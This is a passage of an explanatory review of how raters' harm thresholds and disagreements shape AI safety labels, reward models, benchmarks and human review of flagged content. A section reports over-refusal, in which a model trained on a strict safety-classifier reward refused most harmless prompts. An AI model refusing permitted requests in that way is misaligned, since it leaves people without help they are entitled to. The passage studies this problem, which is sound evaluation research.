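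These differences would all affect agreement in the same direction, so the two studies can't show how much each one matters. But their treatment of boundaries suggests that the rubric had an important effect. Under the VERA-MH rubric, failing to tell users they are talking to an AI is suboptimal but has low potential for harm, so the clinicians didn't have to settle the question on which Rater A and Rater C disagreed. The clinicians' agreement shows that they could apply this standard consistently, but not that they would have chosen it.

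In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) asked two raters seven yes-or-no questions about each of 64 responses to users with delusions or hallucinations. Agreement between the raters, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.80. The researchers had developed the questions with psychologists and psychiatrists, tested them on three sample prompts and refined the definitions that produced poor agreement.

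Reese and colleagues ask raters whether a response challenges the user's delusion and whether it gives any practical advice, and count either against it. But OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) presents a response that does both as a good example. The response tells a frightened user that no aircraft can steal or insert their thoughts, then suggests taking slow breaths and naming five things they can see. Raters using Reese and colleagues' questions would probably agree that it fails on both counts, while those using OpenAI's guide would presumably agree that it passes. Both teams consulted clinicians, so high agreement within each team could hide a disagreement between the experts who wrote the standards.

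### Agreement between clinicians and AI judges

Because clinicians' time is expensive, developers increasingly use an AI model as the judge. Bentley and colleagues gave four models the same form as the clinicians. GPT-4o agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.76 when the researchers included GPT-4o as one more individual rater. Agreement between each model and the clinicians' majority view ranged from 0.77 to 0.82, with GPT-4o at 0.81. Comparing these figures with the clinicians' 0.77 favours the AI, because a majority view contains less noise than one person's ratings and is easier to agree with.

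The four AI judges caught between 77% and 85% of the ratings that the clinicians' majority marked as high potential for harm. Each model was also consistent with itself, with an alpha of 0.92 to 0.98 when it judged the same conversations five times. AI judges therefore have little occasion noise, so running the same judge again is unlikely to catch harm it missed the first time.

Reese and colleagues found more variation between judges. Kappa with the human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 for three AI models, and their majority vote scored 0.74, no better than the best model alone.

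*MHSafeEval* (2026) also found high raw agreement but low kappa when it compared an AI judge with two experts on 100 dialogues between clients and AI counsellors. The judge agreed with the experts on 78% to 87% of the dialogues, but kappa was 0.33 to 0.39. The sample came from a collection of harmful dialogues, so a judge that called almost everything harmful would often have agreed with the experts by chance.

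### What OpenAI's figures show

OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 AI responses to difficult conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance on AI. It reports that they agreed on whether a response was desirable between 71% and 77% of the time, and calls this "fair" reliability, but it doesn't publish a figure corrected for chance. These percentages could mean moderate agreement beyond chance or almost none, depending on how often the clinicians called responses undesirable. If each clinician called half of the responses undesirable, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If each called only a fifth undesirable, it would be between 0.09 and 0.28.

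HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well models answer health questions. Physicians decided whether a response met a specific criterion, such as one about emergency referral. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. At least two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of the decisions were that the response met the criterion, physicians would often agree by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, works out at roughly 0.36.

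HealthBench reports 55% to 75% agreement between physicians, which looks inconsistent with a disagreement rate of 22.5%. The HealthBench figures are probably macro F1 scores, which weight met and unmet criteria equally and are usually lower than simple agreement when one answer is much more common than the other. Borgohain and Mariathas report macro F1 scores between physicians of 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the subject.

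| Study | What raters judged | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | One response, on eight five-point scales | alpha 0.15 |
| HealthBench | One response, on a yes-or-no criterion | kappa about 0.36 |
| Bentley and colleagues | A conversation, with a 30-item form | alpha 0.77 |
| Reese and colleagues | One response, with seven yes-or-no questions | kappa 0.80 |

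Specific yes-or-no questions evidently don't guarantee agreement, since HealthBench used them too and its raters still disagreed. Those raters were a much larger and more varied group than six colleagues at one company, and the criteria covered all of medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas found slightly more disagreement about criteria that required a value judgment, but the wording of the criteria explained only about 1% of the variation.

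#### Strict physicians or difficult cases

Borgohain and Mariathas also treat the data as a noise audit. Differences in how strict the physicians were (level noise) explained 2.4% of the variance in their decisions, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. They attribute the remaining 81.8% to pattern noise and occasion noise. That figure is too high because it includes real differences between responses. Even if the physicians had always agreed, some responses would have met a criterion and others would not. The disagreement rate implies that noise accounts for about 60% of the variance, and that level noise is about 4% of that noise.

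Even with this correction, the physicians showed much less level noise than the Norwegian child welfare workers, and far less than the three psychiatrists scoring boundaries. Removing the seven most unusual physicians barely changed the disagreement rate. But the physicians gave only yes-or-no answers, which can make differences in thresholds look like pattern noise, so 4% may understate how much thresholds matter.

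Missing information had a clearer effect. A separate group of physicians had marked which prompts were ambiguous or lacked context, and which raised questions that medicine can't yet settle. Raters disagreed on 28.0% of cases with ambiguous or incomplete prompts, 13.4% of cases where only the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2% of cases with neither problem. This fits B's remark about imagining different users, and it suggests that some disagreement would disappear if raters had more context. Most of it would probably remain, because these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

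Experts can also disagree about incomplete responses. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of Chinese medical models, disputed judgments often involved plausible responses that didn't spell out when a patient needs emergency care. A physician might accept such a response if they assume the patient will know when to go to hospital, and might reject it otherwise.

### Who the raters are

Most people who label AI outputs are not clinicians, and researchers have long suspected that their backgrounds affect what they call harmful. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built an early collection of ratings to study this. They recruited 123 Americans, roughly balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, to rate the same 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They removed 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with the three to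 five more common in safety datasets.

Each rater answered 16 detailed questions, and one "yes" was enough to make that person's overall rating unsafe. Even with this low threshold, the majority of the crowd was more likely than Google's in-house safety experts to call a conversation safe. The two disagreed on 34% of conversations. In 30% of conversations, only the experts said unsafe, and in 4%, only the majority did. The experts wrote rating guidelines as part of their jobs, so they may have been applying company policy while the crowd relied more on its own views.

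The ethnic group with the most internal agreement depended on the statistic. Latino raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, but white raters were the most likely to choose the same answer as the rest of their group. Raters could be removed for giving every conversation the same label. A similar check might have flagged Rater C, who gave 92% of responses the same score for boundaries and had a clear reason. Such checks can remove people with unusual thresholds as well as people who aren't paying attention.

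*ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings from members of the group that a text targeted with ratings from outsiders. Members saw more toxicity than outsiders did in texts about Asian people, but less in texts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. Recruiting members of a targeted group will therefore not always produce stricter labels.

Harm ratings can depend as much on the question asked as on who answers it. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, women gave higher harm scores than men. White raters gave average scores of 0.70 for harm to themselves and 1.04 for harm to other people, while Latino raters gave 0.81 and 1.20. The gap between the two questions was more than twice as large as the gap between White and Latino raters. A labelling guide that doesn't specify whose harm to consider could therefore lead people to disagree even when they see an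 image the same way.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) measured how much raters' traits explain their judgments of harm. They asked 100 Americans to rate the harmfulness of 150 mostly borderline prompts from 0 to 100. Disagreement was greatest for prompts of medium to fairly high harm, such as a question about which objects academic papers most often mention in cases of self-harm. People who had seen more online toxicity gave higher scores, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. But demographic and psychological traits together explained only about 2% of the variance in ratings, or 7% when the researchers allowed traits to interact. The content of the prompts explained 27%.

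Some of the remaining disagreement reflects lasting differences between individual raters. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 100 ratings from one person and asked it to predict that person's ratings of 50 new prompts. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with 25 when it learned from everyone's average ratings instead. These individual tendencies are hard to infer from age, gender or politics, and some may be as simple as always scoring high or low. A company that balances its rater pool by demographic group could therefore still end up with a pool that is unusually strict or lenient, and would only find out by comparing the raters' judgments of the same cases.

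## What disputed labels do to classifiers, reward models and benchmarks

Several raters often judge the same text, but a model usually trains on a single label. The rule that combines their judgments into that label also sets a harm threshold, even if unintentionally.

### How several judgments become one label

Suppose three raters all think a message is 60% likely to lead to harm, but their thresholds for calling a message harmful are 20%, 50% and 80%. Two of the three call this message harmful, so the majority label is "harmful". If a rater with a 75% threshold replaces the one with a 50% threshold, only one of the three calls it harmful and the label becomes "acceptable", even though the message, the written policy and the assessment of the risk have not changed.

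When raters assess cases alike and differ only in their thresholds, a majority vote applies the median rater's threshold, which was 50% and then 75% in the example. The strictest rater could start objecting at 1% instead of 20% without changing any majority label. Calling a text harmful if any rater objects applies the lowest threshold in the group, and requiring every rater to object applies the highest. If raters also rank the cases differently, no single threshold describes the combined labels.

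Labelling projects seldom give every text to the same three people. If a third of a large pool of raters has a threshold of 20%, a third 50% and a third 80%, a majority of three raters drawn at random will label the 60% message harmful about 74% of the time. A training set can therefore contain near-identical messages with opposite labels even when no rater made a mistake.

Something like this seems to happen in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the posts used for training. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) compared the words raters had highlighted to justify their labels. Where one rater chose "hate speech" and another "offensive", 58% of the pairs shared more than half of their highlighted words, and some had highlighted exactly the same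 words. Careless raters would be unlikely to do that, so these raters probably drew the line between the two labels in different places, though they may also have differed over how hateful the words were.

AI raters also disagree with one another. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which tests a safety patch for modified language models, takes its labels from a majority vote of three AI judges. All three agreed on only 22.4% of the 275,966 items. The agreement rates for each pair of judges imply that about 6% of items got three different labels, and a fixed order of priority settled those. On the remaining items, roughly 70% of the total, two judges outvoted the third. Oesterling and colleagues found less disagreement when they compared five AI models on part of BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset. Any two models gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the items.

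### Random errors and systematic strictness

More data can offset random labelling errors, but not a wrong threshold that raters share. Suppose messages should be labelled harmful when they are at least 50% likely to lead to harm, and raters apply that threshold but pick the wrong label at random one time in ten. Of 1,000 similar messages that are 60% likely to lead to harm, they will label about 900 harmful, and a classifier that learns the more common label will be right. If the raters instead make no random errors but use a threshold of 75%, they will label all 1,000 messages acceptable, and more labels from the same raters will repeat the error.

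Adding raters gives a steadier estimate of the pool's median harm threshold, but that median may still be far from the threshold in the policy.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies the same distinction to raters whose judgment shifts with their state while labelling. It cites research showing that neural networks often learn well despite random label errors, but that errors in a consistent direction persist after training. Raters who work under the same conditions may all shift in the same direction, so they can agree with each other and still bias the reward model.

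### What a reward model learns from a split vote

A reward model usually learns from comparisons. Raters see two responses, A and B, and choose one. The model then gives each response a score, r, such that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This is the Bradley-Terry model. Rearranging it gives the gap between the scores:

r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose response A refuses a borderline request and response B answers it. Two thirds of the raters firmly believe the model should refuse, and the other third firmly believe it should answer. A wins two thirds of the comparisons, so the gap between their scores is ln 2, or about 0.69. The gap would also be ln 2 if every rater had the same mild preference for refusing and chose A two times out of three. A dispute between opposed camps can therefore produce the same scores as a weak preference that everyone shares.

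If equal numbers of raters firmly prefer each response, the reward gap between the responses is zero, just as it would be if no rater had a preference. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) constructs a case in which opposed raters produce the same data as indifferent ones, even though one response is best on average. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that the Bradley-Terry model treats differences between raters as independent random biases drawn from one distribution. That assumption doesn't fit raters who split into two firm camps.

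Taking a majority vote before training removes even more information, because A then wins every recorded comparison, as it would if the raters had been unanimous. No finite gap between the two scores gives a probability of 100%, so training pushes them apart until something else stops it.

The Bradley-Terry model also does not account for how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the model ranks responses by how often they would beat the alternatives, a voting rule called the Borda count. In their example, most students using a college admissions chatbot are well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, although the poorer students lose far more than the others gain. By the same logic, a few raters who see a grave danger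 in a response count for no more than the same number who dislike its tone. Raters can also gain influence by misreporting their preferences.

Unlike yes-or-no labels, comparisons cancel out differences in raters' general strictness. A rater who marks every response one point lower than a colleague still prefers the same ones. But strictness does affect the choice when one of the responses is a refusal, because choosing between a refusal and an answer is itself a threshold decision. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which describes an NVIDIA language model, a prompt's label determines what the reward model learns. It learns to prefer an answer to a refusal if the prompt is labelled safe, and a safe response to one that complies if the prompt is labelled harmful.

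*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on two datasets with three to five raters per comparison. Raters had opposing preferences on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. A model that reflected this disagreement would give disputed pairs a smaller score gap than agreed ones. With the paper's Bradley-Terry models, a disputed pair had a smaller gap than an agreed pair 44% to 49% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

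Training on every rater's vote instead of the majority's made almost no difference, although in theory it should have narrowed the gap on disputed pairs. Perhaps the models couldn't predict from the text which pairs people would dispute. Most disputes in these datasets were about things like length and format, and only about 5% involved a choice between a refusal and an answer, so the study is better evidence about reward models in general than about harm thresholds.

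### Over-refusal

A model that has learned too low a threshold for harm refuses harmless requests, which developers call over-refusal. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) measures this effect. Qwen3Guard is a family of safety classifiers from Alibaba's Qwen team that label text as safe, controversial or unsafe. The team used one of these classifiers to train a small language model. A response earned one point if the classifier labeled both the response and the reasoning behind it safe, and zero if it labeled either controversial or unsafe.

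The model's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The test had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, so many of these refusals were appropriate. But if the rate covers the whole test, the model must have refused well over half of the harmless prompts.

The team then tried a second reward that no longer counted controversial responses as unsafe, penalised refusals and gave credit for helpfulness. The refusal rate fell to 5.3%. The measured drop in safety depended on the judge. A classifier called WildGuard rated 98.1% of the new model's responses safe, down from 100% under the first reward, while a large Qwen model rated 86.5% safe, down from 99.7%. The two rewards differ in several ways, so the experiment can't show how much of the over-refusal came from counting controversial responses as unsafe.

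A team can also move a classifier's threshold without changing any labels. When the Qwen team doubled the share of safe examples in the training data, the classifier became more permissive about borderline texts. (A later passage of the report describes the effect the other way round.)

Strict labels are only one cause of over-refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes it to innocent wording in harmful training examples, which the model then treats as a warning sign. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of an early chatbot that might refuse to answer a question about how to "kill" a Linux process. It attributes over-refusal to training methods and to developers' guidelines for choosing data, and says the problem has become less prominent over time.

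### What a benchmark score can show

Suppose a company's policy is to act at 50%, but the people who labelled a benchmark acted at 75%. If 120 of the benchmark's 1,000 texts fall between the two thresholds, a model that applies the policy perfectly will score 88%, while a model that applies the labellers' 75% threshold will score 100%.

Qwen3Guard's results show how large this effect can be. Its strict and loose modes use the same classifier, but strict mode counts controversial texts as unsafe and loose mode counts them as safe. The table gives F1 scores for the largest version on English prompts. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a classifier catches most harmful texts and raises few false alarms.

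| Benchmark | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| Average of all seven benchmarks | 86.2 | 86.3 |

The Qwen team reports an average of 90.0, the best in its comparison, by using the score from whichever mode did better on each benchmark. Either mode alone would have averaged less than the 87.0 of a rival, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B. A company that deploys the classifier has to choose a mode without having the correct labels, so the single-mode averages are a better guide to the performance it would get.

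Correcting a benchmark's labels can also mean changing its threshold. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports an audit that reversed 14.67% of the labels in BeaverTails and 14.44% of those in ToxicChat. All three human auditors had to agree on each change. But the audit focused on texts that CourtGuard's own model had flagged as violations, and the auditors judged them against policies from OpenAI and the industry group MLCommons. Some of the reversed labels may have been reasonable under the original raters' threshold.

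#### Ranking danger and labelling it

A low score may mean that a model can't recognise danger, or just that its cut-off is in the wrong place. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) distinguishes these two problems using pairs of images, one safe and one unsafe. In one pair, a user asks for camera settings to photograph moving trains, first from above a rail yard and then while standing on the track. A small Qwen model gave the safe scene an 8.5% probability of being unsafe and the dangerous one 26.9%. It ranked them correctly, but called both safe because neither reached the 50% cut-off.

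On the benchmark with this example, 12 of the 14 models tested were clearly better at ranking the scenes than at labelling them. Barrios and Barrios divide this gap into three parts. A better cut-off would recover about 4 percentage points for the typical model. Another 5.5 points were lost because the scores of safe and unsafe scenes overlap, so no cut-off could separate them. The remaining 3.4 points were lost because models could rank two versions of one situation but not scenes from different situations. Misplaced cut-offs therefore explain a good part of the errors, but less than half of this gap.

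The same benchmark had a cruder fault in that its unsafe images tended to be larger than its safe ones. A rule that called every image with a side over 640 pixels unsafe was right 82.3% of the time, which matched or beat six of the seven commercial models tested.

#### Marks lost on disputed cases

Muhumuza and colleagues trained a classifier on HateXplain's majority labels. It matched the label on 80% of posts where the raters had agreed, but only 58% of posts where they had not. They attribute the drop to majority voting, but some of it would occur even with a perfect classifier. Suppose 60% of people would call a post hateful and 40% would call it merely offensive. When three raters split two to one on such posts, the majority label will be "hateful" 60% of the time, so a classifier that always gave the most common view would score 60%. Some real posts divide people more evenly than this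 and others less, so the highest possible score is unknown, but 58% might not be far below it.

Scores can also look too good because developers test against combined labels. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier result in which a toxic-comment classifier's score fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once the test took account of outvoted raters. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

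When an AI model scores responses, its own harm threshold affects the result. Zhang and colleagues found that when people disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply with a request, the AI judge preferred the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. Of the 50 most divisive prompts they identified in WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests, 21 involved this kind of dispute, and the judge favoured complying in every one. A developer whose policy is that its model should refuse whenever any rater thinks it should would lose marks for following that policy.

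### Training methods that keep the disagreement

Developers can train a model on soft labels instead of majority labels. A soft label records the share of raters who chose each answer. If two out of three raters call a text harmful, its soft label is 0.67. Developers can also train a model to predict each individual rater's answer. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition for systems that learn from disagreement, included both tasks.

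Soft labels mainly improve a model's confidence estimates, making it less sure about disputed cases. In *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), models trained on the full spread of raters' answers had a calibration error (the typical gap between stated confidence and the truth) of 0.019, compared with 0.082 for models trained on majority labels. Accuracy tends not to change. On HateXplain's disputed posts, Muhumuza and colleagues' soft-label model was right 57.7% of the time and their majority-label model 57.9%. But when the models wrongly classified posts on the border between hateful and offensive, their average confidence was 0.65 with soft labels and 0.71 with majority labels.

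*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, compared majority-label training with methods that keep the disagreement between raters. Across 16 comparisons, accuracy, measured by a version of F1, never changed reliably, but agreement with the individual raters changed reliably in five.

The usual tests still treat the majority label as the truth, so studies that use them may understate what soft labels achieve. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out that if 62% of people choose an answer and a model gives it a probability of 62%, a standard calibration test rates the model as underconfident.

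#### A model of each rater

Muhumuza and colleagues also trained a classifier with a separate output for each of 106 raters and averaged the results. It did better on agreed posts (82.6%) and worse on disputed ones (54.5%), though its average confidence when it was wrong on borderline posts fell to 0.50. They acknowledge that averaging the outputs merges the raters' judgments again, which may erase the minority views the model had learned.

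A much simpler correction is to add one fixed adjustment per rater. In a study cited by Gordon and colleagues, this made a toxicity model far better at predicting individual raters' answers. *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes a more formal version, the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates each rater's threshold separately from the hatefulness of the text. Because the Rasch model assumes that a rater's threshold is the same for every text, it can correct for level noise but not for pattern noise.

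Language models can also imitate raters from a few examples of their labels. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* that this method predicted individual raters' answers well, and that pooling the predictions produced competitive soft labels. This agrees with Li and colleagues' results for GPT-4.1.

Jury learning uses such predictions to let developers choose whose judgments determine a classification. Gordon and colleagues' system models every rater in a dataset, and the developer specifies a jury, for example six women and six men from given ethnic groups. The system repeatedly draws raters who match the specification, predicts how each would judge the text, averages each jury's scores and takes the median of those averages. Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for toxic comments. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the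 raters behind a large toxicity dataset, and the change in membership altered 14% of the classifications. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier.

#### Rewards with a spread

A distributional reward model gives each response a range of scores instead of one. Zhang and colleagues' distributional models identified disputed pairs better than guessing, scoring 58% to 65% on the measure where ordinary reward models scored below 50%. They predicted which response people preferred about as well as the ordinary models did.

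Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25.1% of the jailbreaks. They also trained distributional models, which predict a range of scores for each response. One of these did worse, at 32.1%, when it ranked responses by their average score. When it ranked them by the score at the bottom 1% of each range, the figure fell to 13.4%, and accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. Recording the disagreement made the model safer only when the researchers also gave priority to the most negative judgments.

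Comparisons alone can't establish how divided people are. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) notes that different combinations of average score and spread can predict the same preferences. For instance, a model's predictions stay the same if it doubles both the difference between two responses' average scores and the spread around them.

### The system still has to act

A chatbot must either answer a request or not, and a filter must either block a text or let it through. A soft label of 0.67 doesn't determine which action to take. If a company blocks everything above 0.5, it is again using a majority vote and the median rater's threshold. With the three original raters, blocking when at least one objects would apply the 20% threshold, and blocking only when all three object would apply the 80% threshold. Gordon and colleagues accept that any classifier must favour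 some people's views over others', and argue that developers should make the choice openly.

The best argument for keeping raters' separate judgments is that a company that stores only majority labels can't later find out what a stricter rule would have done. Soft labels, which record the share of raters who object to a message, make this possible, but that share is not the probability that the message will lead to harm. If three raters all accept a message with a 15% probability of harm, its soft label is zero. But if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act once the probability reaches 10%. To apply that rule, it would also have to ask raters how likely they think the harm is.

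Some proposals for including minority views implicitly lower the threshold for harm. Oesterling and colleagues built simple models of what different demographic groups consider unsafe, and found that most groups objected to some responses that the majority had called safe. They suggest adding each under-represented group's rules to the majority's, so that the system flags whatever any group would flag. Because these rules can only make a text look less safe, every addition produces more flags and probably more false alarms, and none helps a group that thinks the majority is too strict.

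Another approach is to train several models with different values. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a set of reward functions that split between responses in the same proportions as the raters did. Each function can be used to train a separate model. The paper acknowledges that a single standard may still be appropriate for safety. A person's choice of chatbot tone doesn't affect anyone else, but a chatbot that helps with weapons puts other people at risk.

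Developers can also leave the decision to someone else. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) labels texts and images on five levels and uses the highest and lowest only when its AI judges are unanimous, so users of the labels must decide how to treat the middle three. *SingGuard* (2026) is a safety classifier whose rules the operator can rewrite at any time. That suits a company with unusual needs, but thresholds may then vary between operators, as they can with Google's adjustable filters.

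The remaining option is to send disputed cases to a person. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of cyberbullying, notes that a model's uncertainty can be used to select these cases, but that it is unclear whether rater disagreement would select them better. With either method, one reviewer then uses their own threshold to decide a case that three raters could not agree on.

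## How reviewers' thresholds affect the checking of AI decisions

Companies that use human review usually have a model flag items and a reviewer confirm or dismiss each flag. They act only on confirmed flags, so the reviewer's harm threshold can matter as much as the model's cut-off.

### Two filters in a row

Suppose a company has 100,000 items, 100 of them harmful. Its model flags 90% of the harmful items (its hit rate) and 5% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). The reviewer therefore receives 90 harmful items and 4,995 harmless ones. If the model and the reviewer err independently, the system's hit rate is the product of their hit rates, and its false-alarm rate is the product of their false-alarm rates.

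Reviewers A and B from the earlier example are equally skilled, but A is stricter. A acts on 93.3% of harmful items and 30.9% of harmless ones, while B acts on 69.1% of harmful items and 6.7% of harmless ones.

| | Harmful items confirmed | Harmless items confirmed | Share of confirmed items that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Model and Reviewer A | 84 | 1,540 | 5.2% |
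| Model and Reviewer B | 62 | 334 | 15.7% |

Both reviewers remove most of the false alarms, but neither can recover the ten harmful items that the model missed. If B takes over from A, the system catches 22 fewer harmful items, even though the model and the written policy stay the same. The model's accuracy figures would not show this drop.

Suppose a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. When one conversation in ten was harmful, the best cut-off was 1.0, midway between A's 0.5 and B's 1.5. Here fewer than 2% of the flagged items are harmful, so the best cut-off rises to about 1.9, which is above both reviewers' cut-offs but much closer to B's. A reviewer at 1.9 would confirm only 48 harmful items, along with 140 harmless ones.

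#### When the model and the reviewer make the same mistakes

It is optimistic to assume that a reviewer's errors are independent of the model's, because a reviewer who reads the same text may be misled by the same phrase. In the worst case, the reviewer would also misjudge every harmless item the model flagged. Reviewer A would then confirm all 5,085 flags, so the review would change no decisions. Reviewer B would confirm up to 69 of the 90 harmful items, slightly more than before, but also all 4,995 harmless ones.

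Real reviewers probably fall somewhere in between. If B confirmed a quarter of the model's false alarms instead of 6.7%, about 1,250 harmless items would be wrongly confirmed as harmful, nearly four times the number given by the multiplication. A company that tests its reviewers on a random mix of items could therefore greatly overestimate how well they catch the model's false alarms. It would need to test them on items the model has flagged. It would also need to check some unflagged items for harm the model missed, though a reviewer who tends to miss the same things as the model might overlook it too.

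### A score for images of child abuse

A current example of the two-stage design is the image classifier that OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Older tools recognise known child sexual abuse material by its digital fingerprint. The classifier looks for new material and gives each image a score to guide human reviewers (Technopolis News, *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings*, 2026). Organisations can use it free of charge if they can review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (ROOST, *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency*, 2026). A similar tool from Google uses its score to prioritise images for review (OpenAI, *Build with child safety in mind*).

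OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, so each flag would be about twice as likely to be right. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) also gives results from companies that tested the classifier early. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material, and one in four flagged cases at invideo AI led to a ban.

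These two figures don't show that the classifier worked better at fal. The first covers only high-confidence flags, and a company may want more evidence to impose a ban than to confirm an image. Both figures also depend on the reviewers' thresholds. If fal's reviewers knew that the classifier was confident, some of the 72% may reflect their trust in it.

Human review can't correct the classifier's most worrying weakness. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. A reviewer as strict as A, who confirmed 93.3% of the abuse images in every group, would lower the system's hit rates to 57% for images tagged as Black and 79% to 84% for the others, leaving the gap almost as wide.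 Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the disparity, since other developers of such classifiers publish no comparable figures.

### What rarity does to a threshold

People's thresholds tend to move when the thing they are looking for becomes rare, but experiments have found movement in both directions. In a simulation of airport baggage screening, people missed many more guns and knives when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 2%. They had started to require stronger evidence before reporting a weapon. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) describes many replications of this result, known as the low prevalence effect.

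Adding reviewers may not help if the rarity of the cases they are looking for affects them all in the same way. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and majority votes of seven students missed even more. If each person has a 51.1% chance of missing a cell, a majority of three will miss it 51.6% of the time, and larger groups will miss it slightly more often. When 25% of the cells were cancerous, individual students were right more often and voting reduced misses.

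Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. In every group, 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. The platform mixed in images with known answers and told people after each one whether they had been right. For some groups 20% of these images were cancerous, and for others 50%.

With the 20% mix, people missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on about 10% to 15% of the others. With the 50% mix, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms. The feedback had moved their thresholds even though the unlabelled images were the same. Some of the extra misses in the 20% groups may have been a sensible response to the prizes, which depended on performance on the known images. Demanding stronger evidence before calling a cell cancerous improves accuracy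 when most of those images are harmless. A company that considers a miss worse than a false alarm would still want to prevent these extra misses.

#### When the concept of harm widens

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found the opposite effect in seven experiments with Harvard students. In the first, 21 students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from purple to blue, and decided whether each was blue. For about half of them, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The others saw a constant mix, and their judgments didn't change.

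The same thing happened with threatening faces and, in the experiment most like content review, with unethical research. In that experiment, 84 students played members of an ethics committee and judged 240 short proposals. At first, a third of the proposals were clearly unethical, but for half of the students this share later fell to about 4%. By the end, those students rejected ambiguous proposals more often than at the start. One such proposal was to give people a plant that supposedly relieved itching but actually caused it.

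The students gave only yes-or-no answers, so either their assessments of the proposals or their thresholds for rejecting them may have changed.

Students' judgments shifted even when Levari and colleagues warned them, in one of the dot experiments, that blue dots would become less common. In another experiment, the researchers asked some students to stay consistent and offered some of those a chance of a $10 bonus for doing so. Instructions alone didn't reduce the shift. Students who were also offered the chance of a bonus shifted about 30% less than those given no instructions, according to the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model.

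#### Which effect to expect

Lyu and colleagues suspected that feedback explained the contradiction. They asked people online to judge coloured dots as the share of blue ones fell from 50% to 10%. The 51 people whose data they analysed did the task once with feedback after each answer and once without. As blue dots became rare, people called fewer dots blue with feedback and more without it. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed, so the difference was in their thresholds.

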